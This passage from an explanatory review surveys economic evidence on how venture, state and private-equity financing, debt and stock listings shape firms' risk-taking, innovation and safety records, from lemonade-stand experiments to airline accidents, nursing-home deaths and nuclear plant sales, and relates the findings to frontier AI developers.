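Fewer managers chose the state's requirements on project risk or time horizon as the main drawback. This is surprising, since short horizons were a major complaint in Wang's interviews. The two findings may be compatible, because the 2021 results count only each manager's most important complaint, and "interference" could include pressure for quick results. Private Chinese funds also have short lives, so managers may not see a government deadline as unusual.

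The experiment asked managers to rate offers of money but did not observe what they did after accepting one, which is the larger gap for AI developers. A manager who resents interference might object to being told to invest in a local factory or to be careful. The experiment therefore cannot show whether state money makes a company more cautious or more reckless.

### Paying people to try something new

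In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested whether people explore more under a contract that tolerates early failure and rewards later success, as Manso's model predicts. Participants at a Harvard laboratory ran a computerized lemonade stand for 20 rounds. In each round they chose a location, price, color, and how much sugar and lemon to use, then saw their profit and some customer feedback.

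Participants began with a letter from the previous manager, who had done well selling expensive, sour, green lemonade in the business district but had never tried another location. The best strategy was to sell cheap, sweet, pink lemonade near the school. To find it, participants had to give up a recipe that worked and change several things at once, probably losing money for a few rounds.

Ederer and Manso randomly assigned participants to different pay schemes. In two of the schemes, the game ended after ten rounds if total profit was below 800 francs, the experiment's currency.

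| Pay scheme | Choices of a new location, rounds 1–10 | Participants at the best location in the final round |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Half of profits from rounds 11–20 only | 82% | 80% |
| The same, but the game may end early | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with 250 francs if it ends early | 59% | 65% |

People who earned nothing from the first ten rounds explored the most and made the highest average profit, 111 francs a round, compared with 96 for those who received half of all profits. The fixed wage also protected people from early failure, but it gave them no reason to work at the problem, and they kept poorer records of what they had tried.

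Participants might have taken the contract as a hint that exploring was wise. To test this, Ederer and Manso showed 70 new participants two of the contracts and assigned each person one of them by rolling a die. The gap remained, with 69% of those paid only for later profits finishing at the best location, compared with 39% of those paid for all profits.

In a second experiment, 30 people were told the odds. They had two turns to dig for gold and kept a tenth of what they found. Digging on one mountain cost 0.25 nuggets and yielded 100 nuggets half the time. Digging on the other cost 0.75 nuggets. That mountain had a 35% chance of being rich, in which case it yielded 100 nuggets every time, and otherwise it yielded nothing.

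A player paid for both turns can expect 9.5 nuggets from staying on the familiar mountain (2 × 5 − 0.5), and 9.07 from trying the uncertain one first and leaving it if it is empty (0.35 × 20 + 0.65 × 5 = 10.25, minus about 1.18 in fees). A player paid only for the second turn can expect 4.75 from the familiar mountain and 5.57 from trying the uncertain one first. Nine of the 30 players tried the uncertain mountain when they were paid for both turns, and 24 did when they were paid only for the second.

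When the uncertain mountain had only a 5% chance of being rich, an employer would have earned more from ordinary profit sharing than from tolerating failure. An investor who gives an AI developer years to try a new training method likewise needs some reason to think the method might work.

The threat that the game would end early, which resembles an investor's power to refuse the next funding round, sharply reduced exploration. Compensation for failure restored some of it. The evidence that compensation also helped people find the best location is weaker, because the table's last column leaves out those whose game ended early. With everyone included, the difference after ten rounds could be due to chance.

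Participants could also reach the 800-franc target with the old recipe, so changing nothing was the safest way to survive. The result fits Chen's prediction of caution. Ederer and Manso did not test a target that the old recipe was certain to miss. Such a target may be closer to the position of a frontier developer that must beat its rivals.

Random assignment makes this strong evidence that pay schemes changed behavior in the laboratory. But participants earned about $24 for an hour's work, and none had a fortune, a reputation or years of effort at stake. The experiment had no investors, and Ederer and Manso leave open how financing affects an entrepreneur's attitude to innovation. Bad decisions in the lemonade game harmed nobody outside it. The results therefore apply better to a developer's research bets than to its decision to release a potentially dangerous model.

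It is also unclear how well the results hold up elsewhere. *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”* (Huang, 2025) is a registered repeat of the lemonade experiment with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. It was still under way in March 2026, with no results posted.

### What venture investors look for

The most detailed survey of venture investors contains almost nothing about harm to outsiders, partly because it had no questions on the subject. Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2016), in *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?*, questioned almost 900 investors at 681 firms between November 2015 and March 2016. The sample leans toward successful firms and includes about three-quarters of the 50 most active.

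These firms considered roughly 100 companies for each one they backed. The management team was an important factor for 95% of them, the business model for 83%, the product for 74% and the size of the market for 68%. Almost half ranked the team first. Many did little formal analysis. Twenty percent did not forecast a company's cash flows, and 9% used no financial measure to judge a deal.

The investors were relatively unwilling to negotiate over board control or over their right to be repaid first if a company sold for a low price. They were more flexible about redemption rights, which most Chinese venture deals include. After investing, 87% gave strategic guidance, 65% gave operational guidance and 58% helped hire board members. They spent about 18 hours of a 55-hour week working with their companies, so they had many opportunities to discuss safety if they cared about it.

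The full questionnaire from Gompers and colleagues listed possible reasons for choosing a company, reasons for its failure, ways of helping it and measures that matter to a fund's own backers. None of the options mentioned safety, accidents or harm to the public. In one question, Gompers and colleagues asked whether investors demanded a higher return from riskier companies, but the follow-up was about exposure to the stock market.

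The survey is weak evidence that investors do not care about harm to outsiders. The researchers wrote the options, and respondents could add their own under "Other". An investor might also count a reckless founder as a problem with the team, or a likely lawsuit as a flaw in the business model. However, a dozen venture investors tested drafts of the survey, and the final version still had no option for harm to outsiders.

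The survey also covers companies much smaller than frontier developers. A typical funding round was $11 million, and OpenAI's spring 2026 round was about 11,000 times that size. Investors in a small company can often replace its founder, unlike investors in OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Surveys about responsible AI

More recent surveys ask investors about AI directly. Fehlinger (2026), in *Pioneering VC Survey*, surveyed 56 venture investors from September 2025 to February 2026 and reported that 73% thought companies with stronger responsible data and AI practices were more likely to succeed financially. But only 14% rated their own firm's assessment of AI risks as good, and 27% thought they had enough expertise, according to ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*.

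Those 56 people are unlikely to represent venture investors in general, because the survey was run by Reframe Venture, a group that promotes responsible investing, which invited readers of its newsletter to take part. The group also offers investors training and a tool for checking companies' AI practices, so it benefits if investors take the subject seriously.

"Responsible AI" is a broad term as well. ImpactAlpha's examples include reliable systems and careful handling of data, both of which business customers already demand. As in Tsoy's model, an investor can support this kind of safety without giving up profit. The survey did not ask whether investors would accept a lower return, or a six-month delay, to reduce a danger that customers would not pay to avoid.

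*Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI* (Fehlinger, 2025) reports that 75% of surveyed American and European limited partners in venture funds saw the harm that data and AI technology can do to others as a significant long-term investment risk. Limited partners can ask about AI before committing to a manager's next fund, and about half of the 56 venture investors expected the subject to come up when they next raised money. However, expressing concern in a survey does not commit limited partners to act on it. In June, the British trade body UK Private Capital (2026) observed that talk of responsible investing had taken "a back seat" to returns, resilience and sovereignty, although it saw a growing need for such investing.

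Research on listed companies does not fill the gap. *Exploring the relationship between human-centric AI and firm idiosyncratic risks* (2026) found little earlier work on whether investors respond when companies adopt AI meant to assist workers rather than replace them. Adopting such AI is also a different matter from preventing a frontier model from causing serious harm.

No known experiment measures how much investors in AI developers would pay for safety. Colonnelli and colleagues' method could be adapted to do so. Investors could rate hypothetical developers that differed at random in revenue, computing power and how long they tested each model before release. In return, the investors would receive introductions to real companies that matched their preferences. Their ratings would show how much extra revenue a developer needed to make up for longer testing.

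## Statistical studies of venture-backed and state-backed firms

Economists have studied what real companies do with investors' money, which the fund managers' ratings and the lemonade game did not show. They have followed thousands of firms and counted their products, patents, employees, stock-market listings and bankruptcies. But investors and founders choose each other, so firms with different kinds of funding often differed from the start.

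### Choosing bold firms or making firms bold

Suppose there are 100 startups. Half are bold and launch four products each, and half are cautious and launch two. Venture investors prefer bold founders, so they back 40 of the bold startups and 10 of the cautious ones. The venture-backed startups then launch 3.6 products on average, and the others launch 2.4. An economist who compared the averages would find that venture-backed startups launch 50% more products, even though the investors have not changed anyone's behavior.

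Economists distinguish selection, where investors choose companies that already behave a certain way, from influence, where investors change what a company does. Founders also play a part in selection, since those with several offers can turn some investors down.

Anyone who wants to change AI developers' behavior by changing their funding needs to know whether venture funds make founders bolder or merely pick bold ones. If funds merely pick bold founders, giving those founders a more patient investor would not change their plans. Selection could still shape the industry, though, since cautious founders who can't raise money will never train a frontier model. The distinction is unnecessary for only predicting which developers will take large risks, because a venture-backed developer may be bolder whatever the reason.

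These studies measure commercial boldness, such as how quickly a firm launches a product or how much its profits vary, but they do not directly measure external harm. A study of time to market would record the same delay for an AI developer that released a model six months late because it was checking whether the model could help someone make a weapon and for one that was six months late because its engineers fell behind. Similarly, a patent on a way to remove dangerous knowledge from a model counts as much as a patent on a way to run it more cheaply. Economists have counted accidents and injuries under different owners in other industries, but these startup studies did not.

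### Venture capital, speed and patents

Hellmann and Puri (2000), in *The Interaction between Product Market and Financing Strategy*, used hand-collected data on Silicon Valley high-tech startups to compare innovators, which were first with a new kind of product, with imitators, which entered an existing market. Innovators were more likely to get venture capital, which is a selection effect. Startups with venture capital also brought their products to market significantly sooner, and the difference was larger among innovators.

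The faster launches are harder to explain. Investors may have sped up the work with money, contacts and pressure, or they may have backed teams that were already close to finishing. Hellmann and Puri's result fits the common belief that venture investors push for speed but does not prove it. The result also concerns how long a young company takes to launch a product, whereas a frontier developer already has products and decides how soon to replace them.

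Studying whole industries can avoid the problem of selection among individual firms. Kortum and Lerner (2000), in *Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation*, compared venture funding and patents in 20 American industries over three decades. This approach has a different problem, because a promising new technology attracts both inventors and investors. They therefore used a 1979 policy change in which the US government made it easier for pension funds to invest in venture capital. Much of the money that followed came because of the new rule rather than any particular invention.

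More venture capital in an industry was associated with significantly more patents. Between 1983 and 1992, venture capital averaged less than 3% of corporate research and development spending, but Kortum and Lerner estimate that it may have accounted for 8% of industrial innovations. SSTI, an American organization that promotes innovation policy, reported their estimate that a dollar of venture capital was about three times as effective at producing patents as a dollar of ordinary corporate research spending.

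That is fairly good evidence of influence, at least on an industry as a whole, but it doesn't show that today's AI developers would become three times as inventive with venture money. A startup that must impress investors has a special reason to patent its ideas, while an established company may prefer to keep them secret. AI developers can also make very large technical bets, such as a new way of training a model, without filing a patent.

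The estimate may not apply to every technology either. In *Venture Capital's Role in Financing Innovation*, Lerner and Nanda warn that only a very narrow band of innovations meets venture investors' requirements. They are also concerned that a relatively small number of investors shape where much of the money goes. If those investors all favor rapid growth, a founder with a slower plan may have no one else to approach for funding.

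### Patient investors and nervous startups

Xuan Tian and Tracy Yue Wang (2014) measured the failure tolerance Manso described in real venture firms by how long, on average, each firm had kept funding companies that eventually failed. Among venture-backed companies that had gone public, those with more tolerant investors produced more patents, and their patents were cited more often. The link was stronger for companies that faced a high risk of failure. Further tests suggested that the link did not arise simply because tolerant investors had picked more inventive companies.

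This result agrees with the lemonade experiment, in which people explored more when early losses did not count against them. But the main sample included only companies that had succeeded well enough to list on a stock exchange, so it would omit the many hopeless companies that investors' patience may have kept alive. A long wait before closing a failed company could also reflect slowness to notice the problem rather than deliberate tolerance. Tian and Wang found that younger and less experienced venture firms were less tolerant, and traced this to capital shortages and career worries.

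Chen's model predicted that startups would become more cautious if they feared their next funding round would fail. To test this, Chen used data on 148,880 American venture-backed startups between 2000 and 2023. No database records what founders believe about future funding, so Chen inferred it from the news. A large language model labeled Wall Street Journal articles by how much they implied that money would be hard to raise. Chen trained smaller models on those labels and applied them to 4.1 million articles about the startups. Each startup received a score between 0 and 1, roughly the probability that its future funding would be limited, and the average score was 0.12.

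The worry score fell by about 0.03 when a startup raised a round, but returned to its earlier level within two quarters. The main tests cover startups that had raised money in the previous six quarters, because these were less likely to be short of cash already.

A plain comparison of scores and patents would be misleading, since a startup with a bad product may both alarm journalists and invent less. Chen therefore used an instrument, an outside factor that affects the suspected cause but should not affect the result in any other way. It combined the volatility of oil prices and exchange rates with uncertainty about economic policy, measured around the date of each startup's news coverage. Such shocks can frighten investors without giving them any information about a particular startup's technology.

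Chen's later conference poster on the same research, *Financing Risk and Startup Growth*, gives estimates with and without the instrument. The table shows what they imply for a startup whose chance of limited funding rises by ten percentage points.

| Outcome over the next year | Plain correlation | Estimate with the instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | −0.4% | −8% |
| Citation-weighted patents | −0.5% | −10% |
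| Employment | −0.9% | −20% |
| New product trademarks | −0.5% | −9% |
| Chance of listing on an exchange | −0.05 points (could be chance) | −2.3 points |
| Chance of bankruptcy | +0.07 points | +0.55 points |

The startups became more cautious, cutting back most on original, exploratory and breakthrough inventions and less on improvements to existing processes. Despite their caution, startups with a higher score were also more likely to go bankrupt.

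However, the estimates with the instrument are roughly twenty times as large as the plain correlations for patents, employment and trademarks. One possible reason is that news coverage measures founders' beliefs imprecisely, which weakens the plain correlations. Another is that uncertain times hurt startups in other ways. If customers put off purchases because oil prices are swinging, a startup will hire fewer people even if it is sure of its next round. Chen found that the shocks did not predict how startups had performed beforehand, but this test can't rule out other effects afterwards, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size.

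Larger and later-stage startups reacted more strongly than small ones in most respects. This counts against the idea that frontier developers would respond to a funding scare by gambling. However, the median startup in Chen's sample had only 38 employees, and few can have been in a race like the one between OpenAI and Anthropic. A minority of the startups may also have gambled even though the average one did not.

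Even if an AI developer became cautious in this sense, the public would not necessarily be safer. A company that hires more slowly may hire fewer safety researchers, and one that drops exploratory projects may drop a long-term study of how to control its models. A company could do both and still release its next model on schedule.

### What Chinese state funds choose

State funds in China appear to choose different AI firms than private funds do. *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024) traces money from 1,863 government funds, through up to four layers of ownership, to 9,623 AI firms between 2000 and 2023. About four-fifths of the government funds' investments across all sectors went through other funds first.

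By the time of the investment, firms with private venture money had produced about three times as much AI software as firms with state money. By the end of 2023, the state-backed firms had increased their software production by around 500%, growing faster than the privately backed firms, but the privately backed firms had still produced more in total. The growth rates partly reflect the state-backed firms' lower starting point. For example, an increase from two programs to 12 is growth of 500%, while an increase from six to 12 is growth of only 100%.

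Beraja and colleagues argue that the growth is hard to reconcile with the view that officials simply waste money or reward their friends. State funds may know things about local firms that a count of their software programs would miss. As evidence, firms with a hometown investor later outperformed those with an investor from elsewhere, although the two groups had started with similar amounts of software. But firms with private hometown investors also did better, so the advantage may come from being close by. A local government can also help a firm after investing in it, for instance by buying its software, and the comparison does not separate the effect of this help from the effect of choosing good firms.

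State money often seems to bring in private money. Of the 4,115 AI firms that received both, about 71% received state money first. Private funds were also more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the firm directly than when the state's money had come through another fund. This suggests that private investors paid attention to the state's choice, perhaps because it showed that the firm would fit future policy.

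The 71% figure covers only firms that attracted both kinds of investor. More than half of the 9,623 state-backed AI firms (5,508) had no recorded private venture investment, so the figure does not mean that private money followed the state into 71% of the firms it backed. A private fund that invested second may also have been waiting for the firm to grow, with little interest in who else owned it.

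Another limit is that very few of the AI firms Beraja and colleagues studied can have resembled DeepSeek or Zhipu. They identified the firms by searching business registrations for terms such as "robotics", "automation" and "big data", and found 1.4 million.

Mixed funding has looked promising outside China too. Using data from many countries, James Brander, Qianqian Du and Thomas Hellmann (2015) found that companies with both government and private venture investors raised more money than companies with private investors alone. Companies with mixed funding were also more likely to go public or be acquired, which the researchers attributed largely to the extra money. If so, the state helped mainly by providing more money, and any investor with the same amount might have had a similar effect.

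State money may also steer companies toward technologies that the government favors. *Governmental Venture Capital and Startup AI Innovation* compares state-backed Chinese startups outside the core AI industry with similar privately backed ones between 2010 and 2019. The state-backed startups produced significantly more AI patents. Matching similar startups removes differences that appear in the data, but not unrecorded ones such as ambition or a founder's willingness to please officials.

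These comparisons cannot include funds that never invest. By 2021, about two-thirds of China's guidance funds had not invested in any company or other fund. Some had found few good companies nearby, and others held back because officials feared blame. Studies of funded firms therefore miss the most cautious state funds, which may make state investors look more willing to take risks than they are.

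### When cities replaced subsidies with venture funds

Across all industries, Chinese state funds tend to invest in established companies. *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) covers 415,662 venture investments, about 107,000 of them by government funds. Companies with government investors were generally older and had more registered capital than those with private investors. Cheng, Xu and Yang suggest the familiar explanation that officials want safe investments and quick results.

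A state fund can avoid young, small companies and still accept a weak technical record. A 15-year-old factory that has begun to develop software is less technically promising than a young AI laboratory, but it is also less likely to fail.

Cheng and colleagues studied influence using the 2014 reform of China's budget law, which made it harder for local governments to subsidize companies. Cities that had paid the most in subsidies, relative to the size of their economies, had the most subsidies to replace. If one city's earlier subsidy rate was twice another's, the estimates imply that the reform led to about 30% more government venture investments in the first city, 27% more private ones and 5% fewer new firms. The new firms had more capital on average.

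The reform also seemed to increase the number of patents granted, but that result disappeared when Cheng and colleagues allowed each province to follow its own trend. The increase in citation-weighted patents remained.

Because the national government imposed the reform, this is stronger evidence than a comparison of cities that chose venture funds with cities that did not. But the cities that gained the most venture investment also lost the most subsidies, and some of the missing firms may have been ones people would have founded only to collect a subsidy. The estimates show what happened when state venture funds replaced subsidies, so they do not isolate the effect of the funds.

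Isabelle Zhang, a legal scholar, also found that fewer people started firms after cities set up state venture programs. In her study of 280 Chinese cities over 20 years, described in ECGI's *The Hidden Tradeoff in Public Venture Capital*, more new firms appeared in the sectors the government favored and fewer appeared elsewhere. According to Zhang, many programs protect fund managers from liability when they invest in favored sectors but not when they invest elsewhere. These rules give managers another reason to crowd into the same sectors.

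The two studies disagree about innovation. Zhang found a decline in invention patents, which examiners check closely, and a rise in design patents, which they do not. Cheng and colleagues found no decline in patents and an improvement in citations. The studies may have captured different effects, because Cheng and colleagues compared cities by how heavily they subsidized companies, while Zhang compared cities with and without state venture programs. State funding probably concentrates new firms in favored sectors, including AI, but whether it makes those firms more inventive is unsettled.

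### Who kept investing during the trade war

A sudden shock makes it easier to compare investors because it reaches all of them at once. In 2018 and 2019, the United States imposed tariffs on many Chinese exports, which hit carmakers and electronics companies much harder than producers of food or textiles. *Coming to the Rescue* (Chen, Gong and Li, 2022) compares how investment changed in the two groups of industries. The comparison cancels out anything that affected all manufacturers equally, such as a general slowdown.

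The study covered 5,518 venture funds and counted a fund as governmental if the state supplied at least 20% of its money. Private funds became about 2.1 to 2.2 percentage points less likely to invest in the exposed industries in any given quarter, a large drop given that the average likelihood across all funds was only about 3%. Government funds became 0.3 to 0.6 points less likely to invest, a change small enough to be due to chance.

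The government funds had no better prospect of selling their stakes than private funds did. Companies in the exposed industries became about 2.5 percentage points less likely to list on the Chinese stock market, whether their investors were private or governmental. Slow reactions by state officials alone do not explain the difference, because funds with state money but private managers also kept investing more than purely private funds did, as did government funds whose managers had a record of successful sales. This is fairly direct evidence that the source of a fund's money can affect what its manager does, though managers who accept state money may already have been different.

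Government funds made fewer first investments in exposed companies, and in the quarter of industries that faced the heaviest tariffs they cut back overall, though by less than private funds. The investment they kept up was mostly further funding for companies that already had venture investors. In the exposed industries, a startup with twice as many earlier patent applications was about 3.6 percentage points more likely to receive this further funding.

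The government funds' continued support for companies after bad news is consistent with a soft budget constraint. But the funds preferred companies with more patents, which a funder that rescued everyone would have no reason to do. Chen and colleagues think the funds were following a policy of protecting advanced industries. A later version of the study, *Industrial policy in a new era* (2026), again contrasts the government funds' persistence with a general withdrawal of private capital.

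Startups in the exposed industries also responded, filing more patent applications in cities where state funds had been more active before the trade war. The difference was larger among startups with private investors. Chen and colleagues suggest that startups were competing for state money by showing that they could innovate, but acknowledge that some may have filed low-value patents to attract attention.

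If startups take fewer risks when they expect money to run out, a state investor that stays through a crisis may keep them willing to take risks. A Chinese AI developer that lost access to advanced chips, for instance, might find it easier to continue an expensive research program with state backers than with private ones. With that security, it could test its models for longer or build more powerful ones sooner. The trade war data cannot distinguish between these choices because they measure innovation by patents, which could result from either.

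### State owners, sovereign funds and public shareholders

In research on older companies, firms with state owners appear more cautious. Narjess Boubakri, Jean-Claude Cosset and Walid Saffar (2013) studied 381 newly privatized firms in 57 countries. Firms in which the state kept a larger stake took less risk, and firms with more foreign ownership took more, especially in countries with strong institutions. The researchers measured risk mainly by how much a firm's profits varied.

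Part of the difference could reflect which firms a government chose to keep. It may have preferred to hold its shares in a water company with steady income and sell those in a struggling manufacturer. Steady profits are also a poor guide to public safety, because a railway that neglects its brakes may report steady profits for years before a train crashes.

Shai Bernstein, Josh Lerner and Antoinette Schoar (2013) examined the direct private-equity investments of sovereign funds and found that the funds invested differently depending on who ran them. Funds with politicians involved in their management were much more likely to invest at home than funds that used outside managers. They also tended to buy into industries where prices were already high and then fell, while funds with outside managers tended to buy into cheaper industries where prices then rose.

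These results cover what sovereign funds buy, not how they behave as owners. MGX's chairman is a senior official, but its stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are abroad, so it does not closely fit the pattern of political funds investing at home. The warning about expensive industries may be more relevant, because a fund that invests late in a boom and pays a high price needs a very large success to earn its money back.

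The best evidence on public shareholders comes from companies that tried to list. Bernstein (2015) compared American companies that completed a listing with companies that applied and then withdrew. Companies that withdrew might have been weaker to begin with, so Bernstein used movements in the Nasdaq stock index during the two months after each company applied. A falling market makes a company more likely to withdraw but should have little to do with the long-term quality of its research. Chen later adapted this approach to study financing risk.

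Going public reduced the quality of companies' in-house inventions, measured by citations, by about 40%. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed became less productive. The companies still pursued innovation, but they relied more on hiring new inventors and buying technology from outside.

Zhipu, MiniMax, SpaceX and Anthropic all listed in 2026, and Bernstein's result gives some reason to expect their research to change. Their founders' voting power may protect the companies from shareholders who want lower-risk projects or quicker profits, but it cannot stop employees from leaving once they can sell their shares. A developer could lose experienced safety researchers after a listing even if its new shareholders never asked it to spend less on safety.

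## Financing and accidents in other industries

Airlines, factories, nursing homes and nuclear plants must report deaths, injuries or malfunctions, so economists can check whether these become more common when money is short or a new owner takes over. Such reports are a better guide to how many people a company hurts than counts of patents or product launches, which are a poor one. None of these businesses closely resembles an AI developer, but these studies are the closest anyone has come to measuring how financing affects safety itself.

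### Profits and airline accidents

An airline can save money by putting off maintenance or shortening its pilots' training, and in most years nothing will go wrong. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) tested whether less profitable airlines had more accidents, using data on 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. The average airline had 1.35 accidents a year, counting any that involved a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to an aircraft.

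Rose modeled the expected number of accidents as

E(n) = D × exp(βM + other factors),

where D is the number of flights and M is the airline's operating margin in the previous year, meaning its profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue. The other factors include the length of its flights and the share that went abroad. Rose's estimate of β was −0.969. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, which is one standard deviation and so a fairly ordinary difference, therefore went with about 7.4% fewer accidents (0.969 × 0.076 = 0.074). At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million flights.

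Crashes are expensive, so they could cause low profits rather than result from them. Rose largely avoids this problem by using the previous year's margin. Some airlines may also have good managers, who both make money and avoid crashes, but the link grew stronger when Rose compared each airline only with itself at other times.

The link was clearest among the smaller airlines in the sample, and the largest showed no clear effect. Accidents are too rare to settle whether size matters, so Rose also looked at incidents, which are dangerous events short of an accident. Between 1981 and 1986, a one-point higher margin was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines. At the largest airlines, higher margins were associated with more reported incidents. But airlines have some choice about which incidents to report, so a higher number may reflect more honest reporting. Rose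 suggests that the largest airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration may watch them more closely.

Later research complicates the idea that financially weak airlines are more dangerous. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* reports that a study by Madsen of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that accidents were most likely when profits were close to the airline's goal. An accident became 7% less likely for every 10% that profits exceeded or fell short of the goal.

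Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel found a similar pattern in workplace injuries, as the public-health blog The Pump Handle reported. Companies that barely met or slightly beat stock analysts' profit forecasts had higher injury rates than companies that beat them comfortably or missed them completely. A manager slightly short of a target can reach it by cutting a training course, while one far short gains nothing by cutting it.

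The same reasoning may apply to funding that depends on a target, such as the $30 billion that Google can tie to Anthropic's revenue. A safety delay costs most when the developer expects to meet its target by a small margin. Newly listed developers also face analysts' quarterly forecasts, even though their founders hold voting control.

### Debt, injuries and faulty products

A company with heavy debts must pay interest before it pays for anything else, and may struggle to borrow more. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, linked injury records from 2002 to 2009 for 25,380 American workplaces to the accounts of the 2,251 listed companies that owned them. A one-standard-deviation increase in a company's debt, about 22% of its assets, was associated with 5.6% more injuries the next year. For a workplace with 1,000 employees and an average injury rate, that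 means about 44 injuries instead of 41. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5%.

These estimates compare the same workplace at different times, so lasting differences in safety between workplaces cannot explain them. Injuries also rose after debt did, which makes it less likely that the cost of injuries caused the borrowing. But something else that changed at the same time could still explain the link, and Cohn and Wardlaw do not treat the link as strong evidence of cause and effect. They therefore looked at three events that gave companies more or less cash for reasons unrelated to safety.

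| Event | Whose cash changed | Estimated fall in injuries from one standard deviation more cash flow | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tax holiday on foreign profits, 2004 | Companies with profits abroad gained | 8.7% | The amount of extra cash is an estimate |
| Credit crunch, 2007–08 | Companies with large debts falling due lost | 11.9% | The companies compared were already on different paths |
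| Oil price swings, 2002–09 | Oil producers gained when prices rose (only their other businesses count here) | 8.4% | Only 19 oil companies |

None of the three tests would be convincing alone, but they involved mostly different companies and had similar results. It is hard to think of a single hidden cause that would explain all three.

Safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits come slowly and nobody can point to the accidents it prevented. Cohn and Wardlaw give the example of BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 employees in 2005. Investigators partly blamed an earlier decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

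Randall Filer and Devra Golbe (2003) found the opposite, that firms with more debt committed fewer safety violations. Debt might force a company to operate with more discipline, which could also make it safer. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that the earlier study used a small sample and measured violations rather than injuries. A company that postpones training may injure more people without breaking any rule an inspector checks.

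Lenders can contribute to such cuts, even though they are the cautious party in Jensen and Meckling's theory. Loans usually include conditions called covenants, and lenders gain power over a company that breaches one. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplace safety got worse after such breaches because lenders pressed companies to cut costs. Lenders guard against risks to their repayment, and an employee's injury is usually not one of them. Creditors who limit a developer's commercial risks could therefore still lead it to spend less on safety.

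A shortage of money also seems to affect product safety. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or a greater risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. The economists used two sudden drops in cash flow that hit whole industries, and also found more recalls at companies with large debts due when the financial crisis began. Recalls are an imperfect measure because somebody must first notice the defect and admit it. But a company short of cash has reason to delay a recall, which would make the link look weaker than it is.

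Companies in these studies cut safety even though they paid for some of the consequences. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each additional injury reduced a company's value by about $99,000, partly because employees demand higher wages for dangerous work. They warn that this figure rests on many assumptions. If it is even roughly right, a company with enough cash would have had good financial reasons to prevent many of these injuries. Companies have no such reason to prevent harm to strangers who cannot sue successfully, so a shortage of cash might lead to deeper cuts in the measures that protect those strangers.

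### Private equity in nursing homes and factories

A private-equity fund typically buys whole companies, mostly with borrowed money that the companies must repay, and sells them after a few years. It has a deadline, as a venture fund does, but it also controls the companies it buys, which investors in most frontier developers do not. Its purchases therefore show what happens when an investor can run a company as it chooses.

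*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied about 12,400 for-profit American nursing homes between 2000 and 2017, including 1,674 bought by private-equity funds. It followed 4.2 million patients on short stays paid for by Medicare, the public insurance program for older people. Most of these stays followed a hospital procedure, and the outcome was whether the patient died during the stay or in the 90 days after it.

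Deaths in the nursing homes rose by only about 2% after private-equity firms bought them. But the homes had also begun to admit healthier patients, which should have reduced deaths. To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues used how far patients lived from nursing homes as an instrument. Patients usually choose a nursing home less than five miles away, and their addresses had little to do with how ill they were. Patients who went to a private-equity home because it was nearer were 11% more likely to die than similar patients who went elsewhere.

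Under the new owners, nursing assistants, who wash patients, help them move and keep them company, worked 3% fewer hours per patient. The number of registered nurses, who do more of the medical work, rose in homes with sicker patients. The sicker patients seem to have received care as good as before, and most of the additional deaths were among lower-risk patients. The homes' official quality ratings also fell.

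Interest payments more than tripled, and the homes paid more in rent and in fees to their new owners. The homes' reported net income did not change. A fund could therefore earn a good return while the home appeared no more profitable.

Gupta and colleagues could not fully rule out that the funds chose homes that were going to get worse anyway, although there was no sign of this in the years before the purchases. Some patients seem to have benefited slightly. Earlier research on five chains in Ohio found little decline in quality, though it did not look at deaths. Two studies of the COVID-19 pandemic found that private-equity homes did as well as others or better.

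Private-equity purchases had the opposite effect on workplace injuries. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2020), in *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety*, matched 244 purchases of listed American companies to 13,452 workplaces. They compared these workplaces with others of similar size in the same industry, from four years before each purchase to four years after. Annual injuries fell by 0.74 to 1.00 per 100 employees, or 11.1% to 15.0%. The drop began in the second year after the purchase and lasted at least until the fourth.

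Government inspectors making surprise visits were also 22% to 29% less likely to find a serious violation than before the purchase, which suggests that the new owners had not simply discouraged employees from reporting injuries. Most of the job cuts were at safer workplaces such as offices, so closing dangerous factories does not explain the improvement. Executives told the researchers that the new owners collected more data on daily operations and watched managers more closely.

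Debt still seemed to do harm, as injuries fell less when the purchase left the company with more debt, although Cohn and colleagues had debt figures for only some of the companies. Injuries fell more at companies that had previously been under pressure from analysts and short-term shareholders. This suggests that leaving the stock market may have let managers plan further ahead, though the researchers call this idea speculative. They also studied 316 purchases of companies that were already private and found no clear change in injuries.

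### Nuclear plants that changed owners

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent power companies. A regulated utility could usually pass its costs on to customers, while the new owners had to sell electricity at the market price. Critics feared that these companies would neglect safety to save money.

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the reactors that utilities sold with those they kept, and found that safety improved after the sales. The measures included fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, workers' exposure to radiation, and sudden changes in power that indicate a malfunction. Hausman (2014) explains in a London School of Economics blog article that a reactor is very cheap to run once built, so every day of closure costs its owner a large profit.

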